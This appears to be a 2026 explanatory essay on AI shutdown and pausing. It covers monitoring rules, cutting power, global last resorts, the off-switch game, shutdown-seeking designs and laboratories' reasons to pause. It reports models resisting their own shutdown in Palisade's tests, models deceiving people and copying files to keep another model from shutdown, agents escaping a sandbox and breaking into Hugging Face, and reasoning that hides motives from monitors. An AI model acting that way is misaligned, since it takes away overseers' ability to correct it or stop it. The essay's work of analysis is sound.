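Several safeguards offer less protection if one cause can defeat them all. If four safeguards each failed a tenth of the time, independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. But false records could defeat monitoring, hide the stolen credentials and leave both the developer and the operator believing there was no reason to act. If the same deception defeated all four safeguards a tenth of the time, they would fail together in 1,000 of every 10,000 cases. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable hostile system would try to cause this kind of joint failure.

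### Thirty minutes to decide

After the July break-in, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to check the most severe alerts from its monitoring software. The software pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false.

After the June alert, OpenAI's staff were unsure and let the test continue. Under the new deadline, uncertainty is a reason to stop. The company is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

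Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI designed its monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. A pause should therefore come within about an hour of detection. That would have been fast enough to prevent most of the agents' spread through Hugging Face's systems in July.

But the hour begins only when the monitor detects something, and the monitor relies heavily on the models' written reasoning. Research cited by Fortune, some of it by Anthropic, found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it. If that effort failed, the 30-minute rule might never be triggered.

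OpenAI ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Removing people from the decision would make shutdown much faster, as with the automatic rod in Fermi's pile, but it would also cause more unnecessary shutdowns. A monitor that checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would stop ten harmless runs every day. If a dangerous run occurred once a month, there would be about 300 false alarms for each real one. A laboratory could probably tolerate that because it can restart its experiments, but a hospital that relied on an AI to watch its patients could not. Automatic shutdown is therefore easiest to adopt where the AI isn't yet doing anything important.

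Few other organisations have such a rule. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Similarly, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times to find out how a government would cope with a loss of control over AI. Each time, ten to sixteen people played senior American security officials. They first had to advise the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide.

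The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second stage. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out.

The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND invented the scenario and decided how far the agents had spread. The confusion over who was responsible is more informative. Tracing a large cyberattack could plausibly take a week, and in the 60-hour example above, the agents would have become unstoppable before anyone knew what they were.

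### Unplugging a data centre

If nobody who controls the system will turn it off, the government might try to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not do this quickly and legally. They see the courts as the realistic way to force a shutdown, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

Officials would first have to know which building to disconnect. They might have only the internet address of a server that the agent rented through someone else's account. The agent could also be running in several buildings at once, each shared with unrelated businesses.

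Cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers either. Data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events that the white paper cites. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, voltage fluctuations caused 60 data centres near Washington to switch abruptly to on-site generation in the summer of 2024. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators, so that residents would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). To stop the computers, officials would also have to turn off the generators or wait for the fuel to run out. Turning off the generators would probably mean getting into the building, where someone could simply switch off the machines.

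Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law does not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site. It also does not cover the possibility that events inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

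These findings apply to a fairly narrow range of emergencies. Colgan and colleagues recognise that officials might well ignore the legal obstacles if an AI threatened the whole country. They also think that cutting the power would probably fail, even with perfect laws, if an agent could move to new computers faster than people could find it and issue an order. Cutting the power is most useful against a moderately dangerous system that is stuck in a known place. A slow court order is a weakness in that case, because the system may escape before the order is issued.

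Building the control into the chips would avoid some of these difficulties. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests chips that stop working unless they receive a "keep-alive" message every minute. The authorities could then shut a system down just by withholding the message, without having to find the building or deal with its generators. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar, in which chips would not run without an operating licence.

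A keep-alive signal would create a new point of failure, since anyone who blocked it could shut down every hospital and bank that used the chips. It would also do nothing about chips people had already bought. Scribner notes that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use it.

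### One building or the whole world

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks the difficulty of stopping an AI depends mostly on how far it has spread. He told Hall that a cutoff switch for a system in a known place is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same worldwide would be "almost impossible". He believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

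Vermeer had examined the worldwide case in detail a year earlier, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper considers three last resorts that the United States might conceivably attempt alone and at short notice. All three are meant for an AI so dangerous that stopping it would justify enormous damage.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the effect on computers would be highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be better shielded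 than most buildings. The pulses would be more likely to wreck the power grid and communications that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but also hard. Officials could try to disable the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this perhaps the most manageable approach. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so it would be about a day before most lookups failed. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

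Officials could instead disconnect the undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 active exchanges and about 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Hospitals, banks and power stations would lose the internet they use to operate, but every existing copy of the AI would keep running wherever it was. Officials would then have to find those copies without using the internet to organise the search.

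Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue one. Some would use up the computing power it needs, and "hunter/killer" programs would try to delete it. He regards these programs as speculative, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that the priority must be to prevent an AI from spreading worldwide. In concrete terms, many systems would cross the "critical level" in the window formula when copies started running where people could not find or reach them.

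It may still be possible to switch off a system after a sudden jump in its ability. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes quicker shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centres as perhaps "a minor palliative" if AI crosses a hidden threshold and improves very fast. This may be too pessimistic about a system that is still in one building. However intelligent it becomes, it has to copy its files to another computer before it can run there. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit a second would take more than two hours, or about nine days if its owners had limited the connection to a hundredth of that speed.

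Such a limit would give people time even after a jump, but it is only a partial defence. The system could do harm through its existing connection without moving, or persuade someone to raise the limit.

### Why an AI might avoid the off switch

So far, the main obstacles have been human delay and the layout of computer networks. A system that tried to stay on would be a harder problem. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) begins with the best-known reason to expect this, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to understand this, it has a reason to disable the switch.

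The argument applies to almost any goal, because nearly all goals are easier for a machine to achieve while it is still running. The machine does not need to fear death or have any feelings about itself. Experiments with simple systems provide some support. Researchers trained game-playing programs to seek out unfamiliar situations, and the programs learned to avoid dying, even though death only sent them back to the start of the game. They had seen the start so often that returning to it earned them no reward.

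A machine's reason to avoid shutdown may still be weak. If resisting takes effort, risks failure or conflicts with its other goals, the machine may do better by allowing the shutdown. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that would give it a reason to allow shutdown.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot with a plan can carry it out, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the person wants, but doesn't know whether the person will like the plan.

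Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of helping the person, which adds 10 points, and a 40% chance of harming them, which subtracts 10 points.

| What the robot does | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is best because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad. The off switch therefore gives the robot useful information, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, carrying it out and asking first would both be worth 10 points, and even a small penalty for waiting would make the robot go ahead without asking.

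The result is weaker if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would ignore anyone who made mistakes more than 5% of the time. So a machine could stop deferring just because it had become better informed than the people in charge of it, or believed it had.

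The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further doubts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An AI may not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it may fail to learn their actual preferences from what they do.

The main difficulty is that the robot in the game already cares about what the person wants. Suppose it instead gets 10 points for finishing its plan, whether or not the person likes it. It then expects 10 points from going ahead and only 6 from asking, because the person will stop it 40% of the time. Its uncertainty about the person's wishes now gives it a reason to avoid the switch. Developers do not know how to give a large model a precise goal, so they cannot install the one in the game. The game is best understood as a description of what they should aim for.

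### What models do when told they will shut down

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested the coffee argument on real models in 2025. It gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could interfere with the shutdown, and the researchers recorded how often it did.

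OpenAI's o3 interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had been explicitly told to. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the tests to other models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some versions of the test, a model interfered up to 97% of the time despite instructions not to.

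The rates depended heavily on the wording. Models tended to interfere more when the message said that they would never run again. Contrary to Palisade's expectations, they were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of a model's instructions meant to have the most authority.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models interfered because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also found that clearer instructions helped, but some models still interfered.

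The tests were also artificial because the shutdown would have turned off only the computer the model was working on, while the model itself ran on its developer's servers. The results are therefore poor evidence that models want to survive, but better evidence for Russell's argument, which assumes only that a machine is determined to finish its task. The DeepMind result is encouraging because it suggests an easy remedy for today's models, but an off switch should work even when the instructions are careless.

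The results of a newer experiment are harder to explain as models simply trying to complete a task. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would cause another AI model to be shut down. According to Fortune (2026), all seven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, acted to preserve the other model. The researchers report that the models deceived people, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other model's files, although nobody had told them to protect it.

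All seven models sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, but this is little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. A model's need to stay running to finish its task doesn't explain the behaviour, since it can usually finish whether or not another model survives. Perhaps the models were imitating the loyalty described in human writing, or treated deleting a model as a harm to avoid. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for laboratories that use one AI to monitor another, because the monitor might fail to report a model in order to keep it from being shut down.

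### Making shutdown the goal

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that if an AI will try to prevent anything that stands in the way of its goal, as in the coffee argument, developers could make shutdown the goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had already proposed a version of this, which they called shutdown-seeking AI.

An AI whose only goal was to switch itself off would be useless, so Conitzer gives it a second goal of doing helpful work and makes the off switch hard to reach. A weak AI does the work because it can't reach the switch, but an AI capable enough to be dangerous can reach it and turns itself off.

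He imagines two sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, and the off switch is outside that one but within the outer one. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them also lets the AI reach the switch. For example, if they worry about the AI getting unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear that it could manipulate people, they can let it reach the switch by solving puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

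Conitzer's AI would try to set off the alarm, whereas most safety systems of this kind have to catch an AI that may be trying to avoid them. Developers could therefore add the idea to other safeguards rather than rely on it alone.

He acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stayed off. It might delay its shutdown while it prepared a better plan, or waste time trying to reach the switch when it should be working. People might also come to depend on an AI for years before it found a way to turn itself off, leaving them without it.

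The idea also assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they intend, a difficulty it shares with the off-switch game. A model trained to complete every task might finish its second goal before shutting down, and change a good deal of the world in the process.

Conitzer gives four conditions under which the method would guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level above which the AI can reach the switch. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they build a more capable one. That system must actually press the switch, and the developers must then stop making stronger AI. If all four conditions hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because a weaker one will already have switched itself off and led the developers to stop.

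Developers who need to test a system between the two levels can't make large jumps in ability. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, where a system can reach the switch at 80 and becomes dangerous at 100. If each new model was at most 25% more capable than the last, no model could skip the range between them, because a model below 80 would be followed by one below 100. A developer whose latest model scored 75 could safely make a 10% improvement, which would take the next model to 82.5. A 40% improvement would take it to 105, so the first model able to reach the switch would already be dangerous.

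Developers could allow for larger jumps in ability by making the switch easier to reach. If an AI could reach it at 50, even a doubling would not skip the gap. But the AI would then turn itself off at half the dangerous level, when it was still safe and probably very useful, so its owners would have a strong reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it back on.

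## Would people decide to stop?

Owners who would hurry to switch a useful AI back on would probably also be slow to switch it off. Even when a system is easy to stop, somebody has to decide that stopping it is worthwhile, often before the facts are clear. Vermeer, who thinks a local off switch would be technically simple, told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because shutting a system down disrupts operations and puts its owner at a competitive disadvantage.

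### The price of stopping

Suppose a pause would cause a loss *C*, a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and the pause would reduce the probability *p* of the catastrophe by a fraction *e*. The pause prevents a loss of *epL* on average, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose a laboratory's newest model is behaving strangely. Stopping work on it for a month would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a cyberattack that would do $1 trillion of damage. For society as a whole, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of the attack would otherwise be above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion saves $1 billion on average.

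The laboratory cannot lose more than it is worth, say $50 billion, and other people would bear the rest of the damage. On that basis, a pause is worthwhile for the laboratory only if the risk is above 4%. The laboratory might also lose $2 billion of business to rivals during the month, which would raise its threshold to 12%, although society loses little when customers switch companies. If rivals carry on with equally dangerous models, the pause might remove only a sixth of the risk.

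| Who decides | Cost of the pause | Harm they would bear | Share of the risk removed | Pause pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1/2 | 0.2% |
| The laboratory | $1 billion | $50 billion | 1/2 | 4% |
| The laboratory, if it loses customers | $3 billion | $50 billion | 1/2 | 12% |
| The laboratory, if its rivals also carry on | $3 billion | $50 billion | 1/6 | 36% |

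Society's threshold would also rise if the rivals carried on, but only to 0.6%. Although the dollar figures are invented, a similar gap will exist whenever a company bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If the chance of the attack is 1%, the pause prevents $5 billion of damage on average, five times what it costs, but 99 times out of 100 there would have been no attack anyway. If a manager ordered ten such pauses, there would be a 90% chance that none was needed. Even a pause that did prevent an attack might look like a waste of money, because nothing would have happened. Managers who make the right decision should therefore expect to look wrong most of the time, which would hurt their chances of promotion at most companies.

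If the catastrophe is human extinction, *L* is so large that the formula justifies a pause at almost any probability and is little help in deciding when to resume. *C* should also include benefits that people lose by waiting, such as earlier cures for diseases. The most uncertain quantity is *e*. If nobody uses the time to make the system safer, *e* is close to zero and a pause is hard to justify even when *C* is small.

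### Dependence and competition

The cost of stopping also grows as people come to rely on a system. If hospitals and banks used the model in the example, and a month without it cost them $100 billion, society's own threshold would rise from 0.2% to 20%. A warning that would justify stopping an experimental model might therefore not justify stopping one that much of the economy depends on. This is a weakness in the gradualist case, because people could become dependent during the same years in which they have time to notice warnings.

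Some of that dependence is financial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A long pause would therefore hurt many people who have never used the technology.

The prisoner's dilemma in that title is a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, and still choose to speed up whatever the others did. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories in this position. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Speed improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

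In Gan's main example, the racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, so much of the danger would remain.

The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until his laboratories chose to race, so those probabilities are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how strong competition must be to explain such a race. At racing speed, a month's delay reduces the accumulated danger by about 11 times the reduction that would persuade a laboratory to wait if it had no prize to win. The large benefit from slowing down depends on Gan's assumption that safety research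 keeps progressing. Without that progress, a slower takeoff can be more dangerous, because people spend longer living with systems that could fail.

Governments face a similar problem. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. Bessent's objection would be much harder to answer if Chinese laboratories could advance as fast without those models.

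### Drawing the line beforehand

A company can make stopping easier by deciding on the conditions for it before it has a valuable model to lose. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computers, and set thresholds for each. If a model reaches a threshold in testing, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model or, at the highest levels, before developing it further.

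On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, in cybersecurity. Before anyone had proved that it had, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and began to monitor all use of the model with tools, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

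But people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. Platformer reported in July that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI's models had already reached the critical level. Legal thresholds have to exclude harmless oddities, but they can also exclude serious incidents. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, points out that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

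A company that writes its own threshold, runs its own tests and interprets the results also has three chances to decide that it need not stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would make a failed test at one laboratory a reason for others to pause as well. It describes four versions of the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
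- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

Under the second and third versions, no company has to stop while its rivals carry on. But these versions involve competitors agreeing to hold back their products, which may break antitrust law. A government could remove that obstacle by writing an exemption or imposing the rule itself.

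### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic had gone further than most companies in promising to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

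Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. Fudan University describes a laboratory report that argues for such a mechanism. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the field safer, so well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped.

Critics think Anthropic is helping to drive the race it warns about. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision and the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

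In Gan's model, a lone pause achieves much less than a shared one, which partly supports Anthropic's position. But the critics have a good point about commitments. A promise to stop is meant to bind a company when stopping would hurt it, and competition is the most predictable reason that it would. If a company drops its promise when rivals get close, outsiders should trust its next promise less. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would answer Anthropic's objection and still commit it to something.

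### What OpenAI stopped

The July incident tested whether a company would stop without an agreement. OpenAI shut off its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The agents had first learned to leave each other messages during such training. The company put its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies".

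Even so, the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause, though it gave no total. Staff moved from other work to security and alignment. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to give up some research to run it, even after the pause ends.

Stronger models soon followed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported a delay to Astra and a broader change in how laboratories thought about scaling safely. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that it might have critical hacking abilities. Five days later, the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

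At the end of September, OpenAI called off the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Much of the paused research had clearly resumed by then, but no one appears to have publicly confirmed that the largest run has restarted.

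### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, workers at the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This request to make a future pause possible was easier to sign than a request to pause now would have been.

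In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If Hubinger is even roughly right, society has a very strong reason to slow down. Yet Anthropic could not lose more than its own value in such a catastrophe, so its commercial incentives would give it little more reason to avoid killing everyone than to avoid bankruptcy.

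On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that the executives also wanted stronger safeguards and oversight backed by government.

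The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not slow anyone down. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Audits might make each step safer, but in his model a laboratory that signs gains as much from racing as it did before.

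Anthropic announced two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call. The announcement is consistent with his wish for everyone to slow down together, but also with a company wanting credit for caution without giving anything up. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suggests looking at lobbying. He told his followers that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

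Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, told Axios that laboratories would not escape the trap without rules "enforced uniformly and fairly" (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). The laboratories now largely agree with her publicly, but no such rules were in force by early December.

### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National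 Intelligence.

The bill would give the decision to an official instead of a company with money at stake. The official would have other reasons to hesitate, including the fear of damaging the economy or helping China. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition would certainly cover the July attack, but it might also cover many small mistakes, so someone would still have to judge which ones were serious enough to justify an order.

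The bill was still in committee in mid-September, Hall reports, and there is no sign that it has moved since. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In the four months after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. A national switch could still be useful against a dangerous system running in a British data centre, though the argument is a fair objection to relying on one for protection against AI worldwide. The government does not appear to have changed its position by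 December.

### Two readings of the pause

The encouraging reading is that a modest incident led to a real and expensive pause. The agents had killed nobody and had taken a limited amount of private data. Even so, OpenAI interrupted training on its most valuable products, held back its largest run and accepted a permanent increase in its costs, though no law required it to. It paused alone, in the middle of a race, and was still among the leaders when it released Astra in September. A short pause is evidently less ruinous than people claim when they argue that competition makes stopping impossible.

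OpenAI had also shown that it could stop over a less serious problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July, describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. Staff turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Gradualists expect developers to learn from weaker systems in this way.

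The pause can be read as discouraging because it was voluntary, partial, short and late. OpenAI chose what to stop, for how long, and what evidence it needed to resume. Despite signs of trouble in May and June, it paused its training only after the agents had broken into another company. Two weeks is also very little time to make progress on alignment, which Pachocki does not think any laboratory has solved well enough.

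Both readings fit the facts because they rest on different standards. The pause was long enough to repair known weaknesses in OpenAI's computers and improve its monitoring, but far too short to test whether a company would give up its competitive position. Pausing was also comparatively easy because the agents were taking a test, and no hospital or bank depended on them finishing it.

The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that people can stop in time. OpenAI acted on test results and its researchers' concerns, before the public had the model and without waiting for another attack. But cancelling a release does not remove the model from the company's own computers, and the July agents did their damage without being released. It would be harder for a laboratory to halt the training of its best model because of a warning that might be false, while a rival was about to overtake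 it, and no laboratory is publicly known to have done so.
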